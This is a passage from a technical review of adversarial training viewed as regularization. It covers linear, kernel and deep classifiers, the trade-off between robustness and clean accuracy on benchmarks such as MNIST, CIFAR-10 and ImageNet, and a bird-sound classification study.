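and for no larger budget. Here α̂ is the vector that maximizes αᵀy while keeping ‖Xᵀα‖ at most 1, X is the matrix with one training example per row, y is the vector of targets, and ‖α̂‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of α̂. They also proved that setting all the weights to zero is optimal exactly when

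δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁

Two training examples are enough to see what happens as the budget grows. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 1 and 2, and let the attacker use the max norm. The weights (1, 2) fit both targets exactly. The two formulas give thresholds of 1/2 and 2/3, and minimizing the worst-case loss directly gives these weights:

| Budget δ | Weights after adversarial training |
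|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | (1, 2) |
| 0.55 | (0, 0.69) |
| 0.60 | (0, 0.38) |
| 2/3 or more | (0, 0) |

Lasso subtracts the same amount from both weights until each reaches zero. As its penalty grows, its solution moves gradually from (1, 2) through (0.5, 1.5) to (0, 1), and then to (0, 0). The adversarial training solution instead jumps directly from (1, 2) to (0, 1) when δ passes 0.5, and then follows the lasso path.

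A single example explains the jump. If the input has length 1 and the target is 1, the worst-case loss is (|1 − a| + δ|a|)², where a is the prediction. As a rises from 0 to 1, the first term falls linearly by 1 and the second rises linearly by δ, so the loss is smallest at a = 1 if δ < 1 and at a = 0 if δ > 1. Ridge regression instead minimizes (1 − a)² + λa², where the benefit of moving a closer to the target shrinks as a approaches it. The solution is a = 1/(1 + λ), which changes smoothly with λ and stays below 1 for any λ > 0.

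Between the thresholds, Ribeiro and colleagues found conditions that make the match with lasso or ridge exact. Every input variable must average zero, all the targets must be positive, and the weights must be small enough that no prediction exceeds its target. All the residuals are then positive and their average equals the average target, so the middle term of the formula becomes a constant times ‖β‖*. With a suitable penalty, lasso then gives the same weights as a max-norm budget, and ridge gives the same weights as an L2 budget. When the inputs are symmetrically distributed around zero, a similar result holds approximately without the other conditions.

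The match is close in real data too. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each, the weights from max-norm adversarial training and from lasso changed in almost the same way as the penalties grew. L2 adversarial training resembled ridge up to a budget of about 0.3. Beyond that, all ten of its weights dropped to zero, while the ridge weights kept shrinking gradually.

These results limit how much a small budget can improve clean accuracy. Below δ̄, the model still fits every training target, including its noise, and adversarial training only selects the exact fit with the smallest norm. Ridge and lasso approach the same kind of solution as their penalties shrink to zero. For large datasets with Gaussian noise, Ribeiro and colleagues showed that their error bound requires a budget above δ̄, which is large enough to stop the model from fitting the noise exactly.

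### Classifiers and the fading penalty

Logistic regression classifies an input as +1 or −1 from the score wᵀx + b. The margin m = y·(wᵀx + b) is positive when the answer is right and grows with the model's confidence. An attacker with a max-norm budget of ε can lower the margin by ε·‖w‖₁, so the loss changes from log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) to

log(1 + exp(−m + ε·‖w‖₁))

Goodfellow and colleagues used this result to explain how adversarial training differs from L1 weight decay, although their printed formula gives the penalty the wrong sign for examples labelled −1. Weight decay adds its penalty to the loss from outside. Here the penalty sits inside the loss, so its effect depends on the margin. If ε·‖w‖₁ is 0.5, the losses are:

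| Margin | Clean loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 5.504 | 0.497 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.974 | 0.281 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.201 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

L1 weight decay with a coefficient of ε would add 0.5 in every row. The adversarial penalty is nearly as large for a badly misclassified example but almost zero for a confident, correct one. It can therefore have little effect on a model that fits well. The penalty doesn't shrink this way for a model that already underfits, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that adversarial training makes underfitting worse.

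Adversarial training also doesn't necessarily keep the weights small. Doubling w and b doubles both m and ε·‖w‖₁. If m is larger than ε·‖w‖₁ on every training example, scaling up w and b pushes the worst-case loss towards zero. Adversarial training rewards a boundary more than ε away from every training example, and scaling w and b together does not move the boundary. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) describes adversarial training geometrically as shifting the data relative to the loss, and weight decay as rescaling the loss.

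Weight decay can still make a linear classifier more robust. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, with a clean error of 1.6% and an error of 99% under FGSM with an ε of 0.25. Galloway and colleagues lowered the error under attack to 64% with strong L2 weight decay and to 43% with strong L1 weight decay, but the clean error rose to about 4% in both cases. The formula predicts the larger benefit from L1, because L1 is the dual of the max norm used by FGSM.

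L1 weight decay and adversarial training differ more when a model has hidden layers or more than two classes. L1 weight decay penalizes the weights as if a single perturbation could fully exploit every class's weights at once, which is usually impossible. Goodfellow and colleagues used this overestimate to explain why L1 weight decay needed very small coefficients in their 2014 experiment.

### Support vector machines and a shared budget

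A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that usually combines a penalty on the norm of its weights with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), which is zero for margins of 1 or more. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that an adversary can produce this penalty exactly. They gave the adversary a total budget c to divide among all the training examples, and showed that

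worst-case sum of hinge losses = clean sum of hinge losses + c·‖w‖*

The proof is short. Moving one example by a distance s lowers its margin by at most s·‖w‖*, which raises its hinge loss by at most the same amount. The total increase therefore cannot exceed c·‖w‖*. The adversary reaches this limit by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, whose loss rises by exactly as much as its margin falls. Such an example must exist for every choice of weights, so the theorem assumes that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly. If one does, the right-hand side is only an upper bound.

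Adversarial training is harsher because it gives every example a separate, full budget. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, giving each one a budget of c could increase the penalty up to a thousandfold. Xu and colleagues considered such budgets too pessimistic because they let the adversary shift all the data in the worst way at the same time. This was their explanation for why ordinary norm penalties had often outperformed classifiers with separate budgets when the real disturbance was neutral noise. Separate budgets also put the penalty inside the loss, which becomes max(0, 1 − m + ε·‖w‖*), so examples with large enough margins contribute nothing. The SVM theorem therefore does not cover adversarial training as people usually practise it.

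Xu and colleagues concluded from their result that robustness is the reason regularized SVMs generalize well. They treated each test example as a perturbed copy of a nearby training example with the same label. If the two lie within a distance c, the loss on the test example is at most the robust loss on the training example. They proved that the share of test examples with no same-label training example within that distance shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. If they are right, the robustness and generic-regularization explanations are the same for SVMs, because the same term in the loss both regularizes the model and makes it robust.

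The proof needs an enormous amount of data, though. It divides the input space into cells with sides of c/√d, where d is the number of input coordinates, and relies on training and test examples falling into the same cells in similar proportions. For images of 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and a c of 2.8, each side is 0.1 long and there are 10⁷⁸⁴ cells for each label. Real images occupy only a small part of that space, but the proof doesn't use this fact. It shows that robustness is enough for good generalization as the amount of data grows without bound, but not how much robustness contributes with a dataset the size of MNIST.

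### The gradient penalty in deep networks

A deep network's loss is not a simple function of its input, but over a short enough distance it is nearly linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δᵀ∇ₓL(x)

The attacker now has the same problem as in linear regression, with the gradient in place of the weights. The largest possible value of δᵀ∇ₓL is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, which gives

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε·‖∇ₓL(x)‖*

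*Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) contains a proof of this kind for any Lp norm. Under the max norm, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and the FGSM step attains it. In the linear regression example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −2 times the residual times the weights. Its L1 norm is 0.42, which multiplied by the budget of 0.1 gives 0.042, the middle term of the exact formula. The approximation omits only the remaining 0.0049.

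Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the clean and adversarial losses equally, which halves the penalty to (ε/2)·‖∇ₓL‖*. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) derived this version and confirmed experimentally that adversarial training closely matches an explicit gradient penalty.

The penalty fades with confidence here too. Classification networks give each class a score, called a logit, and convert the scores into probabilities p. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the chain rule gives

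∇ₓL = Jᵀ(p − t)

where t has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input. A network can shrink this gradient by making its logits less sensitive to the input, which makes J smaller. It can also become more confident on the training examples, which makes p − t smaller. If it does so only by scaling up all its logits, every decision boundary stays where it was and the network is no harder to fool.

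### Random noise as a penalty

Random noise leads to a different penalty. If the noise has zero mean and is independent between coordinates, the linear term δᵀ∇ₓL averages to zero, and the next term in the expansion becomes the largest one left:

expected L(x + ξ) ≈ L(x) + (η²/2) · (sum of the second derivatives of L with respect to each input coordinate)

Here ξ is the noise and η² is its variance in each coordinate. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) works this out for a network trained with squared error. For a single output f with target t and loss ½(f − t)², the sum is the squared length of the gradient of f plus a term that multiplies f − t by the second derivatives of f. This second term can be negative, so minimizing it directly could fail badly.

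Bishop showed that the troublesome part drops out at the minimum. With a large dataset and a flexible enough network, the best f(x) is close to the average target at x, so f − t averages to nearly zero. The remaining penalty is

(η²/2)·‖∇ₓf‖²

This noise penalty is a Tikhonov regularizer, meaning that it penalizes a function's squared derivatives to keep the function smooth. For a linear model, the gradient of f is the weight vector, so the penalty is again the ridge penalty. Bishop also treated cross-entropy loss, where the penalty is ‖∇ₓf‖² divided by f(1 − f). For a logistic output, this equals f(1 − f) times the squared gradient of the score before conversion to a probability. That factor approaches zero as the output approaches 0 or 1, so the noise penalty, like the adversarial penalty, fades once the network is confident. The weight decay penalty does not fade with confidence.

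Halving the budget halves the adversarial penalty but quarters the noise penalty, so at small budgets noise has almost no effect by comparison. The penalties also use different norms: the max-norm adversarial penalty uses an L1 norm, while the noise penalty uses a squared L2 norm. For a gradient spread evenly over 784 pixels, the L1 norm is 28 times the L2 norm.

*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) extended the expansion to the next order for attacks with an L2 budget. This added a squared term that resembles the penalty from Gaussian noise. In this approximation, adversarial training combines something like noise training with a larger term, the gradient penalty.

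Whether stronger noise could replace that term depends on the norm. In linear regression, noise gives ridge regression, and so does adversarial training with an L2 budget under the conditions that Ribeiro and colleagues identified. Noise of the right size then leads to the same weights, so using the worst-case direction adds nothing. A max-norm budget instead leads to lasso, which sets some weights exactly to zero and can be fitted without attacks. Independent noise with equal variance in every coordinate cannot reproduce this effect at any strength, because ridge shrinks weights without selecting among them.

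Virtual adversarial training also fits this scheme. Its worst-case penalty is ε²/2 times the largest eigenvalue of the curvature matrix H, while random perturbations of the same length give an average penalty of ε²/2 times the mean eigenvalue. Longer random perturbations can match the size of the worst-case penalty, but they still don't concentrate on the direction of greatest curvature.

### Where the approximation fails

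The gradient describes the loss only near the input. Suppose the loss stays flat as a coordinate rises from 0 to 0.05, then climbs with a slope of 10. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the first-order formula predicts no penalty, but an attacker with a budget of 0.1 can raise the loss by 0.5. Networks with rectified linear units have many such kinks. For a budget as large as the one in the 2014 experiment, the first-order formula is at best a rough approximation.

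Training can make the approximation worse. A network trained on one-step attacks can learn a loss surface that curves around the training examples so that the gradient no longer points towards the worst perturbation. Its loss under FGSM is then low, but an attack with several steps still succeeds. Researchers call the sudden onset of this problem catastrophic overfitting. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) traces it to the neglected higher-order terms, because a single step no longer finds the maximum when the loss surface is highly curved. The network overfits to the weak one-step attack, and not necessarily to the clean training data.

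### Adversarial training as a penalty on the operator norm

PGD looks at the gradient again after each step, so a penalty on a single gradient doesn't describe it well. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, found a more suitable quantity. The operator norm of the Jacobian J is the largest output change that an input change of size 1 can cause in the linearized network:

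‖J‖ₚ,q = max over ‖v‖ₚ = 1 of ‖Jv‖_q

The subscripts p and q indicate which norms measure the input and the output. If both are L2, the operator norm is the largest singular value of J, or its spectral norm.

A network of rectified linear units divides its input space into cells, within each of which the same units stay active and the network is exactly linear. Within a cell, f(x + δ) − f(x) = Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input. Suppose that all perturbations of size up to ε stay within one cell and that the attacker tries to move the logits as far as possible. The largest movement is then ε·‖J‖ₚ,q, where ‖J‖ₚ,q is the operator norm of J. Each PGD step multiplies by J in the forward pass and by its transpose in the backward pass, much as power iteration does in virtual adversarial training. Roth and colleagues proved that, under these conditions, adversarial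 training is equivalent to penalizing the operator norm for L1, L2 and max norms, in the limit of very large step sizes before projection.

Adversarial training usually violates these conditions. Its perturbations can cross many cell boundaries, and most people attack the cross-entropy loss instead of the distance between clean and perturbed logits. Roth and colleagues therefore tested the equivalence on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training made the network nearly linear around the test images, out to about the training budget, so the theorem held approximately over a much larger region than one cell. It also enlarged the cells around real images, but not those around random points far from the data.

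They then compared adversarial training with a direct penalty on the largest singular value of J at each training image. They set the penalty's strength so that both networks had the same clean accuracy, and the two were then equally robust to PGD. A global penalty, which limits the spectral norm of each layer's weights without regard to the data, gave little robustness. The worst perturbations also aligned with the direction of the largest singular value. This is good evidence that adversarial training works through the network's sensitivity near the data. Because the comparison fixed clean accuracy, it doesn't show which penalty is better for clean accuracy.

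Random input noise moves the logits by an average squared distance proportional to the sum of the squared singular values, whereas the furthest an attacker can move them depends on the operator norm, which is the largest singular value. Suppose one network has singular values 3 and 1, and another has two equal singular values of 2.24. The squares add up to about 10 in both, so noise penalizes the two networks equally, but an attacker can move the logits of the first a third further. In the first network, adversarial training would therefore penalize only the 3, whereas noise would penalize both values.

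### Kernel models in 2025 and 2026

Kernel methods lie between linear regression and deep networks. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are, and the model predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to its training examples. The prediction f(x) can be highly nonlinear in x, but it is linear in a set of implicit features of x, often infinitely many. The norm ‖f‖_H measures the size of the weights on those features and is larger for functions that vary more sharply.

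Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker change the features instead of the input. This restores the exact formula:

worst-case squared loss = (|y − f(x)| + δ·‖f‖_H)²

The attacks covered here include every input change that moves the features by at most δ, so the formula is an upper bound on the loss under those changes. Ordinary kernel ridge regression puts the squared norm outside the parentheses. As in the linear case, this means that a budget proportional to 1/√n needs no estimate of the noise, while kernel ridge reaches the same bound only if its penalty is set from the ratio of noise to signal.

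On several regression benchmarks, adversarial training with this default budget matched or beat kernel ridge with a cross-validated penalty. The results on Abalone, a dataset of shellfish measurements, also include scores under attack. The scores are R², where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is as good as always predicting the average, and negative values are worse.

| Training | No attack | L2 attack, 0.1 | Max-norm attack, 0.1 |
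|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature attacks, default budget | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature attacks, budget 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature attacks, budget 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input attacks, L2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |

With the default budget, the model was much more robust than kernel ridge but no more accurate on clean data. With a feature budget of 0.1, it was even more robust against the max-norm attack but much less accurate on clean data. These results come from one small dataset, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness by itself raises clean accuracy.

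Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, kept the attacks in the input space and used the first-order approximation. For two classes and a max-norm budget, their training objective is

sum over examples of [ L(f(xᵢ)) + ε·‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖₁ ] + (λ/2)·‖f‖_H²

The exact first-order penalty multiplies ‖∇ₓf‖₁ by the slope of the logistic loss, which makes the problem non-convex and hard to solve. Yadav and colleagues made it convex by replacing the slope with its largest possible value, 1. But the slope also shrinks the penalty on examples the model classifies correctly and confidently. Without it, the penalty on those examples stays at full strength, much as it does under weight decay.

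The method made the kernel classifiers more robust. But on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the adversarially trained classifier had the lowest clean accuracy of the 13 models compared. The same kind of classifier without adversarial training had the second lowest, so the choice of model accounts for part of the shortfall.

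## How large can the perturbations be before ordinary accuracy falls?

On MNIST, ordinary accuracy rose when Goodfellow and colleagues let each pixel change by a quarter of its range. On photographs, much smaller changes usually lower it. The size at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the images, the network and the attack, and researchers have several competing explanations for the drop.

Papers on photographs usually measure max-norm budgets in brightness levels, which run from 0 to 255. A budget of 8 levels is about 0.03 on the scale from 0 to 1 that MNIST papers use.

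### Losses on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained Inception v3, a deep convolutional network, on ImageNet in batches of 32 images, replacing half of each batch with adversarial examples. Their attack took one step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. The maximum perturbation was chosen at random for each image, up to 16 levels. Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%, which is 400 more errors on 50,000 validation images. The accuracy of a deeper version of the network fell slightly less, from 78.7% to 78.1%.

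In return, accuracy under the one-step attack at 16 levels rose from 29.5% to 73.9%. But when the attack took many small steps instead of one, the adversarially trained network's accuracy dropped to 1.5%.

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training was regularizing a network that didn't need it. Suppose a network gets 15% of its training images and 22% of its test images wrong. If a regularizer narrows the gap between the two error rates from 7 points to 5 but raises the training error to 18%, the test error rises to 23%. ImageNet models of the time had high training error, so regularization was more likely to hurt them in this way than it was to hurt MNIST models.

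The comparison with random noise fits this explanation. After 90,000 training steps, clean accuracy was 76.8% with ordinary training, 76.5% and 76.6% with two kinds of random noise, and 76.3% with the least-likely-class attack. The margin of error on each figure is about 0.4 points, so noise and adversarial examples gave similar results, and neither improved clean accuracy. Another result fits less well. Removing dropout or label smoothing (a regularizer that softens the target labels) from the adversarially trained network lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 to 0.5 points, whereas a network with too much regularization should have improved. However, differences this small are weak evidence.

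The choice of attack mattered more. Training with FGSM lowered clean accuracy to 74.9%. Because FGSM uses the correct label and takes only one step, its perturbations are simple enough that a network can learn to recognize them and infer the label. In a longer run, the FGSM-trained network classified 87.0% of images correctly after an FGSM attack at 16 levels, but only 76.6% of clean images. Kurakin and colleagues called this effect label leaking. Some of the loss in clean accuracy can therefore come from a flaw in the attack rather than from robustness.

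Mądry and colleagues used PGD, which largely avoids this problem, and clean accuracy fell much more. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, it fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, and accuracy under a 20-step attack was 45.8%. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, even though the budget was 0.3 of the pixel range, nearly ten times as large. A budget that barely lowers accuracy on one kind of image can thus lower it substantially on another. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, so they stay legible under changes that would hide much of the detail in a small photograph.

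Small networks did worst when Mądry and colleagues trained them against PGD. Some gave the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. Similarly, in linear regression, the best weights under adversarial training are all zero once the perturbation budget exceeds a threshold.

Adding clean images to the training batches does not prevent the loss of ordinary accuracy. In *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) gave clean and PGD-perturbed images equal weight, and their CIFAR-10 network's error on clean images still rose from 4.43% to 12.32%.

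### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that some loss can be unavoidable, however good the training method. They constructed a classification task with the following data:

- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- Each of d further features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

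With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time. The sign of any one weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01. The average is then centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

An attacker with a max-norm budget of ε can shift every weak feature by ε towards the wrong label, which shifts the average by ε too. The same budget can't change the sign of x₁ unless ε is at least 1. The two classifiers therefore respond very differently to an attack:

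| Budget ε | Average of the weak features | Reliable feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.13% | 95% |

At 0.06, or 2η, the attacked weak features look exactly like weak features from the opposite class. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for any budget of at least 2η, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

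robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the right-hand side is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the reliable feature.

The bound comes from cases where x₁ points to one label and the weak features point to the other. In clean data, these conflicts make up 5% of cases, and the weak features are right. To reach 99% clean accuracy, a classifier can err in only 1% of cases, so it can follow x₁ in at most a fifth of the conflicts. After the attack, conflicts make up 95% of cases, and x₁ is right. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from the clean ones, so it still follows x₁ in at most a fifth of them, which adds at most 19% to its accuracy under attack. In the remaining attacked cases, x₁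 and the weak features agree on the wrong label. A classifier that got those right would misclassify the far more common clean cases that look the same, so these cases can't raise the bound.

More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the data distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues showed that adversarial training finds the robust solution here. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, under mild conditions on p and η, adversarial training gives clean and robust accuracy of exactly p, while ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy.

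This result complicates the robustness explanation, which depends on fragile patterns having little to do with the true label. In the constructed task, these patterns help predict the label, and dropping them lowers accuracy by nearly five points. A real dataset probably contains some fragile patterns like these and others that are accidents of the training sample, which a model does better without. This may be why Tsipras and colleagues saw accuracy rise with small training sets, though it fell with their full ones.

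It is unclear how closely photographs resemble the constructed task. One objection is that people seem to recognize images both accurately and robustly. Tsipras and colleagues replied that models beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore. Their best evidence comes from linear classifiers trained to distinguish 5s from 7s. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one ignored them. When they trained an ordinary classifier on only the better-correlated pixels, it was robust without adversarial training. Adding less correlated pixels made it more accurate and less robust, as the theorem suggests. However, a linear classifier for two digits is much closer to the constructed task than a deep network for photographs is.

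### Perturbations that change the true class

A simpler explanation is that a large enough perturbation turns an image into a real example of another class. If two images from different classes differ by at most 0.1 in every pixel, an attacker with a max-norm budget of 0.05 can turn both into the same midpoint image. Adversarial training then uses two different labels for the same input, and no classifier can match both. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image into the same uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues pointed out.

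This sets an upper limit on useful budgets, but the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 appears at budgets well below it. Tsipras and colleagues used a max-norm budget of 0.125, or about 32 levels, to make CIFAR-10 images look like another class, and they considered training against such attacks impossible. The loss of 7.9 points occurred at 8 levels. Some ambiguous images may be close enough to another class for 8 levels to matter, but such images would have to be common to account for most of the loss.

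### Regularization that is too strong

Wen, Li and Jia (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, developed the idea that adversarial training regularizes too much. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with budgets that included 4, 8 and 16 levels. As the budget grew, the gap between training loss and test loss shrank, as expected with a stronger regularizer, but the training loss and the share of misclassified test images both rose.

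On the two CIFAR datasets, the test loss fell while the test error rose. This can happen because cross-entropy loss depends on confidence. One error in which the correct label gets a probability of 0.1% has a loss of 6.9, while two errors in which it gets 40% have a combined loss of only 1.8. With larger budgets, the networks made more mistakes but were less confident in them. Their scores for the correct class and its closest rival moved closer together, so more test images ended up slightly on the wrong side of a decision boundary.

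Wen and colleagues traced this to the individual layers. The singular values of a layer's weight matrix measure how much it stretches input changes in different directions. With a larger budget, these values became more alike in most layers, so those layers responded more evenly to changes in different directions. This makes it harder for a small perturbation to change the prediction. Wen and colleagues conjectured that it may also suppress the differences between classes, if the layers can't distinguish those from adversarial changes.

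Evidence suggests that the amount of regularization isn't the whole problem. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Wen and colleagues, a larger perturbation budget widened the gap between training error and test error but narrowed the gap in loss, so the networks overfitted more when measured by accuracy. Lamb and colleagues froze the internal features of trained networks and fitted a small network on top of them to random labels for 10,000 examples. It reached 92.1% accuracy with features from ordinary training and 97.0% with features from adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore made random labels easier to fit, whereas strong regularization should make them harder to fit by discarding information.

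Lamb and colleagues then added another regularizer by training on weighted averages of pairs of clean images and of pairs of adversarial images, with the labels weighted in the same way. The clean error fell from 12.32% to 6.45%, with robustness at about the same level. If the network had simply been over-regularized, another regularizer should have raised the error. Comparing 6.45% with the 4.43% error of ordinary training slightly understates the remaining loss, because averaging images also tends to improve ordinary networks. Even so, much of the loss on CIFAR-10 came from the training method rather than from an unavoidable conflict in the data.

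### Small budgets on ImageNet

*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) kept separate normalization statistics (the averages and variances that a network uses to rescale its internal signals) for clean and adversarial images, and used only the clean-image statistics at test time. This raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, from 84.5% to 85.2%. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reproduced the effect on a smaller network, gaining 0.8 points with seven times the usual training computation.

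The budgets were small, between 1 and 4 levels, and the best one depended on the size of the network:

| Network | Ordinary | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 (small) | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| EfficientNet-B7 (large) | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

The small network gained 0.3 points at a budget of 1 level but lost 0.2 points at 4. These differences are close to the sampling error for 50,000 images, and Xie and colleagues chose the best budget using the same images they used to report accuracy. The large network's gain is harder to dismiss because it appears at every budget and reached 0.8 points at 6 levels. The number of attack steps rose with the budget, so the table does not isolate the effect of perturbation size.

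Even without separate statistics, EfficientNet-B7 gained 0.6 points at 4 levels. At the same budget, the older ResNet-50 lost 3.2 points and the much deeper ResNet-200 lost 1.4. The safe budget for ImageNet therefore depends on the network, and the ResNet results suggest that the network's design matters as well as its size. Xie and colleagues believed that earlier researchers saw only losses because they used weaker networks and budgets of 16 levels. Xie's group thought that smaller perturbations keep adversarial images statistically closer to clean ones, so one network can learn from both more easily.

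### Bird sounds

The main recent report of a gain is Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues' *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025). They trained networks to identify bird species from spectrograms, images of how a sound's frequencies change over time. The training recordings mostly feature one bird at close range. The test recordings come from microphones left in the field, where several species may call at once over wind and other noise.

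They compared ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with AudioProtoPNet, which uses the same network but classifies a sound by its similarity to learned prototypes. Their score measures how well a model ranks the clips that contain a species above those that do not, averaged over species, with 1 as a perfect score. One version of their training perturbed the spectrogram to raise the classification loss. Another perturbed it to change the network's internal representation as much as possible. They tried five budgets on recordings from one nature reserve:

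| Model and target of the attack | Ordinary | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, loss | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| ConvNeXt, representation | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| AudioProtoPNet, loss | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| AudioProtoPNet, representation | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Every perturbation budget improved the score over ordinary training. The smallest budget gave at least two-thirds of the best gain in each row, and increasing it 200-fold changed little. If the input perturbations were producing the gain, their size would probably matter more.

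Other parts of the training method could also explain the gain. The method perturbs the network's weights to raise the loss, by up to 0.5% of the size of each layer's weights, and penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed spectrograms. Ordinary training did neither. Heinrich and colleagues did not report a run that perturbed only the weights, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the perturbed spectrograms. The runs with a budget of 0.001 are close to such a control, but even spectrogram perturbations that small can affect the network. A ten-step attack of that size lowered the ordinary ConvNeXt's score on these recordings by about a tenth.

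With the budget fixed at 0.1, Heinrich and colleagues tested the models on seven other collections of field recordings. Training with attacks on the loss raised AudioProtoPNet's average score from 0.38 to 0.42 and ConvNeXt's from 0.38 to 0.41. The gains were very uneven. AudioProtoPNet improved from 0.25 to 0.32 on noisy recordings from the Amazon basin but did not improve on two other collections. The results also depend on the measure. In recordings from the High Sierra Nevada, ConvNeXt's score rose slightly, but the share of clips for which its top answer was correct fell from 61% to 53%. For each setting, the researchers trained five networks and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, but did not report how much the five differed.

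The gains tended to be larger when the test recordings differed more from the training recordings, although seven collections are too few to establish a pattern. The test recordings are unaltered, but unlike the test images in MNIST or CIFAR-10, they come from a different source than the training data. Adversarial training may help here because it prepares a model for unfamiliar conditions, and it could still lower accuracy on new recordings like those the model was trained on.

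The models also learned to withstand less than the budget of 0.1 suggests. The researchers trained them with a one-step attack. When they tested the models with a ten-step attack at half that budget, every model lost more than four-fifths of its average score. A large budget with a weak attack may constrain a model less than a small budget with a strong one, which could be why even a budget of 0.2 did no harm.

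### The trade-off in 2026

Researchers still treat the loss of clean accuracy as an open problem. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe it as an obstacle to using adversarial training in practice. Their standard perturbation limit on CIFAR-10 is 8 levels, the same as Mądry and colleagues used in 2017. The loss is still small on easy images, such as the MNIST digits that Johnson and Rim used.

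Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 loses some ordinary accuracy without making the network more robust. They identified training images that a network classified correctly but that an attack could cause it to misclassify with less than a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Shrinking the perturbations on these images left robust accuracy almost unchanged and, with a suitable reduction, improved ordinary accuracy. Shrinking them on the other images made the network much less robust. In their view, full-strength perturbations of images near a decision boundary mostly make the boundary more complicated without helping the network classify new images.

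They used this finding to design a training method that applies smaller perturbations to images near the boundary and adds a penalty to make predictions change more smoothly between perturbed versions of an image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, it gave a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones. This suggests that the networks people train on photographs have not yet reached a limit like the one Tsipras and colleagues proved. The result is consistent with their theorem, which limits the best possible classifier on data of a particular kind.

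## Does adversarial training help more when data are scarce?

If adversarial training improves clean accuracy by reducing overfitting, it should help most when there are few training examples. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by training networks with PGD on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet's animal photographs into broad classes such as dogs and insects. The smallest subsets had roughly 1,000 images for MNIST and Restricted ImageNet and 100 for CIFAR-10.

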